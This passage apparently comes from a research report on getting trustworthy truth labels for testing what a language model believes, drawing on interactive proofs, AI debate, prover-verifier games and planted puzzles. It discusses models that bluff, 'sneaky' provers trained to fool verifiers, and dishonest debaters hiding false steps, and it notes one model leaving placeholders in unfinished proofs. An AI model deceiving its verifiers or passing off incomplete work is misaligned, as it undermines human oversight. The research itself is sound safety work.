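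Christiano doubted that training on some kinds of question and testing on another would work by itself, so he proposed also rewarding plausible answers to the held-out questions. Someone who knows no French can tell, for example, that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about the author's mood. Rewarding plausibility leaves models that are either honest or good at bluffing. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

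In the discussion under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The commenter argued that the training is consistent with complete honesty, with answers that are coherent but often inaccurate, and with everything in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent under enough checks takes so much work that few ways of answering would pass. The result would then depend on whether telling the truth is the easiest of these to learn. This is the earlier argument about simplicity, with plausibility checks in place of theorems.

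In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tested methods on models that make statements they believe to be false. The best methods included fine-tuning on generic anti-deception data. This is mild evidence that trained honesty can extend beyond its training examples, but the study didn't test cases where people have no way to know the answer.

Success on any test set labeled by a checker wouldn't count against the checker-running simulator. Suppose researchers choose a signal using theorems and find that it also works on programs. This would count against the possibility that the signal is right only about theorems, but not against the simulator, because the imagined person can run programs too.

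Labels from a source other than the checker can rule out this simulator. The vault operator who secretly exploited flaw 9 knows what happened, and neither a checker nor an observer would reveal it. A signal that detects the tampering isn't the simulator defined here, but it could be a more elaborate one whose imagined person has both the checker and the operator's secret. Each new source of labels requires a longer description of the simulator, while the description of the model's own view stays the same. How strongly this favours the model's own view depends on whether the model marks truth in the same way across all these subjects.

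## Which questions can be checked, from short witnesses to interactive proofs

The more kinds of question a checker can settle, the more ways researchers have to catch a wrong candidate. Factoring is an easy case, because the checker only has to multiply two numbers. Many other questions have no such short evidence, and computer scientists have spent about fifty years working out which of those a checker can still settle.

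### Short witnesses and missing ones

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the witness's length and the checking time each grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The standard example is satisfiability. Given a formula of true/false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", the question is whether any assignment of values makes it true. For a formula with 300 variables, the witness is a list of 300 values, which the computer checks by substituting them into the formula.

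A "no" answer may have no comparably short witness. Trying every assignment of 300 variables would take 2³⁰⁰ attempts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Sometimes a short argument can prove the "no" instead. The formula (a or b) and (not-a or b) and (not-b) has no solution, because the first two parts together force b to be true and the third forces it to be false. Combining parts in this way is called resolution, and the reasoning of most satisfiability solvers can be broken down into such steps.

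Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations can be exponentially long. His formulas express the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. A person can refute this claim by counting, and proof systems that can express the counting argument have shorter refutations. But nobody has found a system that gives a short refutation of every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists doubt one exists.

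This makes it harder to assemble labels, because the set needs both true and false statements. Some of the formulas must have no solution. If all of them were satisfiable, every true statement would be "this formula has a solution" and every false one "this formula has no solution", so a rival that reacts only to the word "no" would get every label right. If researchers keep only the unsatisfiable formulas they manage to refute, these may be smaller or more regular than the satisfiable ones, and a rival could detect that too.

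Problems with short witnesses for both yes and no answers avoid this difficulty. Factoring is one, as the true and false statements about 8,051 showed. Another is finding the most traffic that a road network can carry between two towns. A plan that moves 40 lorries an hour shows that 40 is possible, and a list of roads rules out 41 if every route uses at least one of them and their total capacity is 40 lorries an hour.

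### Random spot checks

A checker doesn't need a full certificate if it is allowed a tiny, known probability of error. Multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) with 1,000 rows each takes a billion multiplications by the schoolbook method. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product with about three million multiplications. To check that A times B equals C, the checker picks a column r of random zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r.

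Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose C has 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), which reveals the error.

A correct C always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time. If an entry of C is wrong, switching the entry of r that multiplies it between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results in that row. The difference can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error. With twenty independent choices of r, a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing every time, and all twenty checks together still take only a fraction of the computation needed for the multiplication. The resulting label is about as trustworthy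 as one from an exact calculation.

### A conversation with an untrusted prover

Freivalds's checker works alone, but in the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990, the checker, called the verifier, questions a more powerful party it doesn't trust, called the prover. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes the protocol as replacing a claim about the sum of 2^N values with a single calculation at a random point.

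Take the polynomial

g = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x1·x2

with all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 9 when x1 and x2 each take the values 0 and 1. With four terms anyone can confirm this (0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9), but the procedure is the same when there are far too many to add.

1. The prover leaves x1 open, calls it X, and adds up over x2 alone. It sends the result, 5X + 2. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9.
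2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Substituting it for X gives 27, so the prover must now show that g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) add up to 27.
3. The prover sends g(5, X), which is 17X + 5. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 again, gets 5 and 22, and confirms that they add up to 27.
4. The verifier picks a second random number, say 7. The prover's formula gives 124, which is 23 modulo 101. The verifier works out g(5, 7) for itself, also gets 23, and accepts.

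A prover that claims a sum of 10 can't send 5X + 2, because 2 and 7 don't add up to 10. It has to send a different line, such as 6X + 2. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at 0. If the verifier happens to pick 0, the false line gives the correct value and the prover can be honest from then on. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 32 instead of 27, and the prover has a new false claim to defend. It might send 22X + 5, which passes the addition test. But if the verifier then picks 7, this line gives 58 modulo 101, and the verifier knows that g(5, 7) is 23. The prover has a chance of at most 1/101 of escaping in each of the two rounds, so it succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

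In general, a cheat's chance of success is at most the sum of the highest powers of each variable in g, divided by the number of values the verifier can pick from (Katz, *ZK Proofs*). *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the protocol sound in the proof assistant Isabelle, with a looser limit that comes to 4/101 here. A larger modulus makes the risk negligible. If g has 50 variables, none above the first power, the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms, but the verifier looks at only 50 lines and one value of g. With a prime modulus near 10¹⁸, a cheat succeeds less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

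Interactive proofs provide the evidence that unsatisfiable formulas lacked. With 1 for true and 0 for false, replacing "not a" with 1 − a, "a and b" with ab, and "a or b" with a + b − ab turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for every assignment that satisfies it and 0 for the rest. Adding up the polynomial's values over all assignments therefore counts the solutions. If the prover shows that this count is zero modulo a prime larger than the number of assignments, the formula has no solution. The conversation stays short even if every written refutation is enormous. However, the prover has to compute the sum, which no computer can do with 300 variables.

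Many real programs also round their numbers, which can make a test for exact equality fail. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) extends the protocol to sums that need only be approximately right. The chance that the verifier accepts a false claim then depends on how large the error is compared with the verifier's tolerance, so small errors may pass.

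### What a single prover can show

The theorem IP = PSPACE, proved by Adi Shamir, identifies which problems such conversations can check. IP contains the problems for which a prover can convince a fast verifier of any true answer but almost never of a false one. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that is at most some fixed power of the question's length. The theorem shows that these are the same problems. One of them is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex on a very large board. A winning strategy is too long to be a short witness because it must include a reply to everything the opponent might do, but a prover can still convince the verifier by answering questions. The theorem doesn't limit the prover's computing time, which may be exponential.

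The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem concerns NP and reduces how much the verifier has to read, rather than how much it has to calculate. A prover with a witness can rewrite it in a longer, redundant form. The verifier then reads only three randomly chosen bits, and if the original claim is false, there is a fixed chance that these bits expose it. Repeating the test makes the risk of error as small as one likes. The prover has to write out the whole text before the verifier chooses which bits to read, because a prover that made up each bit on request could make its answers agree with one another. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), sum-check was part of the theorem's original proof.

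Both theorems require a mathematically exact problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorems become false if the calculation can consult a black box, such as human judgement. The example above suggests why, since the verifier had to work out g(5, 7) even though the claim was about zeros and ones. If one step of the calculation is a lawyer's opinion of whether a contract clause is valid, the lawyer can answer when the clause is present (1) or absent (0), but there is no fact about what the lawyer would think if that value were 5.

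*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) recovers part of this for a single prover. One condition is that the calculation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small share of the black box's answers change. Suppose a contract review would reach the same verdict with any 10% of its judgements reversed. To change the verdict, a prover must falsify more than 10% of them, and a random sample of 44 would include a false one with 99% probability. The actual protocols are more elaborate, partly because later questions can depend on earlier answers. No protocol of this kind covers every calculation, because if the verdict depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all.

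### Two provers and a judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different remedy, debate, which adds a second prover. For example, Alice claims that a long calculation ends in "yes", and Bob disputes it. Alice states where the calculation stood at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until a single step remains, which takes twenty rounds for a million-step calculation, and the judge checks that step. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, even when some of the steps consult a black box. However, Chen and colleagues point out that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful.

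Debaters with unlimited computing power don't exist, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of work whatever the dishonest side does. In its simplest form, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that the number of human judgements needed stays constant however long the calculation is. The proof treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. It also requires Alice to write an argument that people could verify in full given enough time.

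A second theorem allows the judges to disagree among themselves. The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice estimates that three quarters of human judges would find a serious flaw in a certain study, and Bob objects. The judges look at that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to her estimate. The number of votes needed again doesn't grow with the length of the review, provided that small shifts in the judges' opinions can't add up to a large shift in the conclusion. But even if the conclusion never shifts by more than the judges' opinions do, the published protocol would need roughly 20 million votes to settle one objection. The theorem covers only judges whose answers vary at random around the right value, and it remains an open question what happens when they are consistently wrong about some questions.

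The judge can settle a debate by reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a circuit of about a million logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 23 bits, 20 for the gate's location and three for its output and two inputs. This example assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads a bit.

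Writing out every step is impossible for very long arguments, but if Alice gives only an outline, she can hide a false step where nobody can find it. The standard example uses the product of two enormous primes. Alice claims that this number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a fast primality test and know that she is wrong, but to find a range that does contain a factor, he would have to factor the number.

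Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore spare Bob the search. He assigns a probability to each of Alice's subclaims, and she has to pick one whose probability is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each a one-in-ten chance of being false, and Alice gains next to nothing by objecting to any of them. The paper proves that a dishonest Alice loses on average to a Bob with somewhat more computing power. An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can't greatly change the conclusion. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round must have few. The human judge is used only in the last round, and the proof assumes that the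 judgement there is right.

An earlier version of that paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error, which three of the authors found and corrected. The corrected version, from July 2026, covers problems that have short proofs of both "yes" and "no" answers. It is also easy to collect a balanced set of labels from problems of this kind.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a stronger guarantee for the same problems. It holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If there is no majority, at least 17 of her 66 must be false, so a paper drawn at random from the 66 has about a one in four chance of exposing her. Sixteen draws would catch her with a probability of about 99%.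 If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false paper is enough to overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him win by showing that her argument depends on every one of those papers.

If each paper's support needs a similar debate of its own, three levels deep, one pass catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 64. About 300 passes raise this to 99%, while checking the entire tree would mean looking at 970,299 items. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking for it. Their proofs, too, treat the human's answer to the final question as the truth.

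Experiments with real judges have had more modest results. In the studies that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges were more accurate after hearing two debaters than after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Some of these tests let the debaters quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's gains over a single adviser were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

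A debate produces a trusted label if it ends with running one line of code, but not if it ends with a human judgement, because the label then still rests on somebody's opinion, though about an easier question than the original. Labels from debates could catch some signals that factoring puzzles miss. But a signal can also represent what a person would believe after judging the debate, just as it can represent what they would believe after running the checker.

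### Trained provers and verifiers

The verifier can be a language model that learns to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a small model to recognize correct solutions to school mathematics problems. A larger model, told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", wrote the solutions. It earned rewards for convincing the small model, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The team then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included these solutions and repeated the process.

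They proved that in an idealized game, where the prover can be any function, the players are at equilibrium if and only if the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them while rejecting every incorrect solution. Training real networks isn't guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium, so the trained verifier's soundness has to be tested. New attacks still fooled verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's training computation until the fourth round. Verifiers with a hundredth resisted every attack the team tried after the initial round. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become any more robust, perhaps because a prover similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes.

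People given 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work as training went on. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, though this comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The model trained to write easily checked solutions was also less accurate, getting about 60% right compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by training one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. Together the two models got 56.9% right, almost the same as the solver alone, while Kim and Lee's version of the original method got 22.3%. They used small, older models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

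*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies a broader family of such games, in which a limited verifier learns to question one or more provers. The paper tests these games on tasks that include validating code.

These methods have a drawback for choosing among candidate truth features, because Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers to train both models. The methods can extend existing labels to similar problems but don't create labels where there were none. Verifiers without such training fail on very hard questions, where they would help most. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had ordinary language models play both roles and found that the verifier's verdicts were little better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

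### Labels bought with computing time

A few dozen labels can be enough to choose among a handful of candidates, so researchers can spend heavily on each label. At five cents per processor-hour, $10,000 spread over 50 labels buys 4,000 processor-hours per label, enough to answer some questions by brute force, without a witness.

Chess endgames are a good source of checkable questions. Programmers start from every checkmate possible with a few pieces and work backwards, marking each position as a win, a loss or a draw. Tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion of them. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force mate. The tables show whether White can force a win from any position they cover, so researchers can draw equal numbers of true and false statements about positions that nobody has discussed.

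Satisfiability solvers can also prove a "no", but the proof can be very long. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek settled how far one can colour the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ... red or blue without giving the same colour to any three that satisfy a² + b² = c². A colouring exists up to 7,824, and the list of colours that serves as its witness fits into one kilobyte. No colouring exists up to 7,825, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. This result is now too famous to distinguish what a model believes from what humans believe, but the same software can settle problems that nobody has written about.

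Processor time is wasted on positions where the model can only guess. The time available for each label also shrinks if the candidates are close in accuracy. With the 1,310 labels of the earlier example, each label gets about 150 processor-hours, unless researchers compute labels only for questions on which the candidates disagree.

### Questions with no checker

Some exact questions have no checkable answer. The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, has neither a proof nor a disproof from the usual axioms of mathematics.

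Empirical questions are difficult because a checker can use only what someone has entered into it, and a groundwater program, for example, may leave out arsenic. Measurements will eventually show whether the city's wells contain arsenic, but they rely on instruments, samples and honest records, and in this case they come after people have drunk the water.

Ethical questions are hard to check for a different reason. If the city takes water from nearby farms, a checker can confirm that the division follows a stated rule, such as an equal amount for each person, but there is no agreed procedure for deciding whether the rule is fair.

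An ill-defined question, such as whether the city is well run, doesn't give the checker a precise statement to check. Someone could define "well run" as having buses that are on time on nine days out of ten, but a candidate's correct answer would then show only that it was right about the buses, not about whether the city is well run in the ordinary sense.

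## Puzzles built around a known solution

A planted instance is a puzzle built around a solution chosen in advance, so its maker knows the answer without having to solve it. A computer can produce thousands of these puzzles in minutes, so the trusted labels take very little work to produce. But a puzzle that is too hard for people may also be too hard for the model, in which case the label doesn't help us find out what the model believes.

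### Two hidden primes

To make a factoring question with a known answer, a computer picks two random primes of 125 digits each and publishes only their product. Finding the primes is quick, because about one in 288 numbers of that size is prime and a fast test can identify them. The model then reads a statement about the product, such as "the 60th digit of the smaller prime factor is 5 or more". The question's author, who has the primes, checks the digit and labels the statement true or false.

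With small numbers, the primes might be 2,741 and 6,353, whose product is 17,413,573. The statement "the hundreds digit of the smaller prime factor is 5 or more" is true, because that digit is 7. Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so no second solution can have a different digit, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

In the middle of a large prime, the digits 0 to 9 are about equally common, so a statement that a given digit is 5 or more is true about half the time. The first digit is a poor choice because the smaller of two equally long primes starts with 5 or more only if both do, which happens about 31% of the time. A rival that always answers "false" would then be right in about 69% of cases.

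Fresh primes also rule out memorization. There are more than 10¹²² primes with 125 digits, so a new pair will not have appeared in any training data. The famous challenge numbers are unsuitable because the factors of the solved ones are published, and a model may have memorized them.

### What people with computers can factor

In 1991, the security company RSA published a list of numbers, each the product of two primes, and invited the public to factor them. These challenge numbers show the limit of what people can factor with computers. Cook explains in *New RSA number factored* that their names are confusing because some count decimal digits and others count binary digits (bits). RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, while RSA-768 has 768 bits and is the smaller number.

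The record stood at RSA-250 for six years. Factoring it took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). In September 2026, two engineers factored larger numbers. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 in about two weeks on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. He estimated the cost at about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Steve Weis, of Anthropic, factored RSA-896, which has 270 digits. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* (2026) reports that he used up to 2,048 GPUs for ten days.

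AI systems helped both men adapt existing software to GPUs, but neither found a fundamentally faster method. Anyone could confirm Lu's answer with one division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out.

Factoring far smaller numbers is now routine. The first two rows of this table come from *cuda-mpqs*, a Paderborn University program that factors numbers entirely on GPUs. The programs and chips differ from row to row, so the times are only a rough guide to how difficulty grows.

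| Digits in the product | Computing time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under a minute on one GPU | Paderborn University |
| 155 | About 700 GPU-hours | Paderborn University |
| 260 | About 4,900 GPU-days | Root.cz |
| 270 | About 30 GPU-years | Rzeczpospolita |

A product must therefore have well over 270 digits to be "beyond people with computers". A 617-digit product, the size used in the common encryption standard RSA-2048, leaves a wide margin. In late November 2026, a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048, but no laboratory had publicly claimed this, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) explains that the Anthropic paper many people expected to contain the break concerned other encryption methods.

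The same month, Google published a factoring result by Cogentic, its system of AI agents. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes it as a claimed improvement on the best proven limit for expected factoring time, which dates from 1992. Leaving out smaller terms, both limits have the form

exp(c · (ln N)^a · (ln ln N)^(1−a))

where N is the number to factor. The 1992 limit has a = 1/2 and c = 1, while the new one has a = 1/3 and c = 105. The smaller a wins eventually, but the large c delays this so much that, by this formula, the new limit becomes the better one only at about 18 trillion digits. Even if the proof is right, it does not bring 617-digit numbers within reach.

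Planted factoring questions would be an ideal test of a model's beliefs if the model had a secret fast factoring method. It would know the 60th digit of a prime that nobody else could find, and researchers could score its candidate truth features on thousands of such digits. Without such a method, a model given a 617-digit product has to guess its factors' digits.

### Planting a satisfiability puzzle

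Satisfiability puzzles give the author more control over difficulty, but a careless author can reveal the solution. In the usual form, each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". The author picks a hidden assignment of true or false to each variable, then writes clauses that the assignment satisfies.

The obvious method is to pick three variables at random for each clause and then choose which of them to negate, which gives eight possible sign patterns. If the hidden assignment makes a, b and c all true, it fails only (not-a or not-b or not-c), so the puzzle's author draws at random from the other seven.

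Excluding the forbidden pattern leaks the answer. Across all eight patterns there are 24 literals, and 12 of them agree with the hidden assignment. The forbidden pattern contains three that disagree, so 12 of the remaining 21 agree, and each literal in the finished puzzle agrees with probability 4/7. An attacker can count how often each variable appears with and without "not" and guess the value that agrees with the majority. With 4.27 clauses per variable, each variable appears about 13 times, and the guess is right for about 70% of variables. With 40 clauses per variable, it is right for about 94%.

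Even 70% is a serious flaw when choosing a truth feature, because a signal that only tracks whether a variable usually appears without "not" would predict its hidden value better than most honest guesses.

The repairs change how often each kind of clause appears. Barthel and colleagues showed in 2002 how to choose the proportions so that literals agreeing with the hidden assignment balance those disagreeing with it. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore (2005), in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, hid two opposite assignments and rejected any clause that either one fails to satisfy. This leaves six of the eight sign patterns for a three-variable clause, and together they favour the two assignments equally.

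*Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2007) gives each allowed pattern a weight of q^t, where t is the number of literals that agree with the hidden assignment. Setting q to 1 gives the obvious method. The bias disappears when q² + q = 1, at q ≈ 0.618. With a smaller q, the majority count points away from the solution, which misleads programs that start from a guess and improve it one variable at a time.

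| Method | Clauses with 1 agreeing literal | With 2 | With 3 | Chance that a literal agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven patterns, equally likely | 43% | 43% | 14% | 57% |
| Two opposite assignments | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Weights with q = 0.618 | 57% | 35% | 7% | 50% |
| Weights with q = 0.5 | 63% | 32% | 5% | 47% |
| Odd numbers only | 75% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

The puzzles in the last row have perfectly balanced literals but can still be easy to solve, because every clause has an odd number of agreeing literals. An attacker who knows this can turn each clause into an equation about odd and even numbers and solve the whole set by elimination, as in school algebra. Removing the majority leak therefore doesn't guarantee that a puzzle is hard.

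### Clauses per variable

The number of clauses per variable largely determines how hard a random puzzle is. When clauses are drawn without a hidden assignment, almost all large puzzles have a solution below a ratio of about 4.27, and almost none do above it. Solvers typically struggle most near that ratio, because puzzles with fewer clauses have many solutions and those with many more lead to contradictions sooner. A planted puzzle has a solution at any ratio, but extra clauses leave fewer possible solutions and give an attacker more evidence about the planted one.

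Near 4.27 clauses per variable, the hidden assignment is usually one solution among many. A variable can switch value on its own if no clause depends on it alone. With the obvious planting method, each variable is the only support for 1.83 clauses on average, so the chance that it is the only support for none is exp(−1.83), or about 16%. "Variable 17 is true in every solution" may therefore be false even though variable 17 is true in the hidden one. To label the statement true, the author has to show that no solution makes variable 17 false, which requires a solver. Hiding two opposite assignments makes every statement of this kind false, because each variable is true in one assignment and false in the other. The author can ask instead whether two variables always have the same value, but that also requires a solver.

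Asking only whether the puzzle has a solution avoids this. The true cases are planted. For the false cases, the author draws clauses at random with no hidden assignment and uses a ratio well above 4.27. Each assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so with n variables and m clauses the expected number of solutions is

2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ

With 300 variables and 1,800 clauses, this is less than one in 10¹⁴, and the chance that the puzzle has any solution is no higher. The label "no solution" is therefore as trustworthy as one from a long series of random spot checks, and nobody has to find a refutation.

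The planted puzzles need the same ratio and a method that removes the majority leak. Otherwise a signal that tracks lopsided counts could separate the two groups. Even with both fixes, more complicated patterns, such as how pairs of variables appear together, may still separate them. Researchers can look for such leaks by training a simple classifier on the puzzles' text alone.

### Labels need a belief to test

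In the earlier example, with eight candidates and a model that knew a fifth of the answers, researchers needed about 1,310 labels. For a model that knows a share s of the answers, the same formula gives about 52/s² labels, or about 131,000 if it knows 2%.

Planted labels are so easy to produce that generating 131,000 of them is feasible. But the model's belief now leads by only one percentage point, so a leak that lets some irrelevant signal score 52% would put that signal ahead. The leaks described above, from first digits and from majority counts, each add about 20 points. As puzzles get harder for the model, the author has to make them almost free of leaks.

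Researchers therefore need a range of sizes that the model can often solve and the people it might be simulating cannot.

### Where models start to fail

Researchers can look for that range with generated puzzles, because they can set the size of each puzzle. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 puzzles about people living in a row of houses. A program starts each puzzle from a completed grid of who lives where and owns what, then removes clues as long as the remaining ones allow only that grid. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights, solved nearly all the puzzles with fewer than a thousand possible grids, but fewer than a third of those with more than 10 billion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not write out long reasoning first, fell from about 85% to about 1%.

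A yes/no format can hide such a fall, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned satisfiability formulas into short stories in *SATBench* and asked whether all the conditions in a story could be true at once. The best model tested, o4-mini, was right on 65% of the hard puzzles that had no solution. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of clauses to variables in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* and found that accuracy dropped sharply in the hard region around 4.27, although DeepSeek-R1 did better than the other models.

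*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reported the steepest falls in accuracy. It tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs. The models did well on small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero past a certain size. Part of this result came from flaws in the puzzles. Critics pointed out that one task, in which pairs of people must cross a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Building each puzzle around a known solution would have prevented this mistake. The Tower of Hanoi also takes 1,023 moves with ten discs, so a model may fail to write out every move even though it knows the method.

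These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones can probably solve larger puzzles. The exact sizes matter less than the shape of the curve, which researchers would have to measure again for any model they wanted to probe.

Whether the useful range exists depends on how "unaided" is defined. The classic zebra puzzle, with five houses and five attributes, has about 25 billion possible grids, which puts it in the hardest group of *ZebraLogic*. No one can solve it at a glance, but patient people with a pencil solve it for fun. The range exists if people have only a minute. If a model solves 30% of such puzzles and hurried people guess, about 580 labels are enough. The range is much narrower, and may vanish, if people have an hour and a pencil. If they have computers, there is no sign of it in these suites, since an ordinary solver finishes even the largest grids very quickly.

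Fortunately, the puzzles don't have to defeat people with computers, because their job is only to eliminate a signal for what people believe unaided.

Deciding when to read the activations is a more awkward problem. The reasoning models got their scores by writing thousands of words before answering. If researchers read the activations after that writing, the text already contains the solution, so a signal for what a human reader would believe may also be right. If they read them straight after the question, the model has had only one pass through its layers, and the scores above do not apply. The range of puzzle sizes it can solve in one pass is surely smaller and has to be measured separately.

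Researchers could get around this by fine-tuning the model on the factors of a few thousand newly made products, then asking about digits of those factors. The model would know the answers without any calculation, and no person would know them unaided. But the model would have learned them from text that somebody wrote, so a signal for "what the writer of this document believes" could match every label.

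## Experiments with proof-checked mathematics

A capable model may know enough mathematics to judge a theorem it has never seen, but it can only guess at the digits of a hidden prime. Labeling a theorem takes more work, though, because someone has to translate it into a formal language and prove it before a checker can confirm the proof.

### From a theorem to a label

*Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 150 olympiad problems in both ordinary language and Lean. The set includes the claim that no prime that divides 2ⁿ + 1 leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8. Turning this claim into a label takes four stages.

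1. The informal statement is the English sentence, which the model will read.
2. The formal statement is one line of Lean. It declares two whole numbers n and p, assumes that p is prime and divides 2ⁿ + 1, and claims that p % 8 ≠ 7, where % gives the remainder.
3. A person or a program writes a Lean proof of that line. One proof treats odd and even n separately and uses standard results about square numbers and remainders.
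4. Lean's kernel checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

The kernel cannot check whether the Lean statement means the same as the English sentence. *MAGENTA*, by Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a system that starts with a problem in ordinary language and produces a checked proof, using a language model to compare the two statements. Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate" because the proof's relevance to the original problem depends on how faithful the translation is.

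### Why an unproved theorem gets no label

A failed search for a proof is weak evidence that a theorem is false. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, tested 14 models on two sets of 50 theorems, all meant to be provable. One set contained competition problems, and the other contained theorems that build on longer chains of definitions. Each model had up to 32 tries per theorem and received Lean's error messages after each failure. The best model on the competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still failed on 8% of them, and the best on the other set, Claude Opus 4.7, failed on 14%. Many failures came from misused Lean commands, bad syntax or unfinished proofs, and Opus 4.7 often wrote a placeholder instead of completing the proof.

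Marking unproved theorems as "false" could make researchers pick the wrong signal. Suppose they have 100 true and 100 false statements, and their prover finds proofs for 88 of the true ones. The other 12 are wrongly labeled false. A belief feature that classifies all 200 statements correctly scores 94%, while a signal that tracks how easily the prover can prove a statement scores 100%.

Labeling a statement false therefore requires a proof of its negation. The claim about 2ⁿ + 1 becomes false if researchers change its remainder from 7 to 3, because 3 divides 2¹ + 1 and leaves remainder 3 on division by 8. To label the changed claim false, they write its negation in Lean ("there are an n and a prime p such that ...") and supply n = 1 and p = 3, and the kernel confirms that these values satisfy it. If researchers can prove neither a statement nor its negation, they should leave the statement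 out.

### Matching true and false statements

True and false statements also have to look alike, or a signal that tracks wording or length could match the labels. One way to arrange this is to vary both the number and the word "never":

| Claim about the primes that divide 2ⁿ + 1 | Remainder 7 | Remainder 3 |
|---|---|---|
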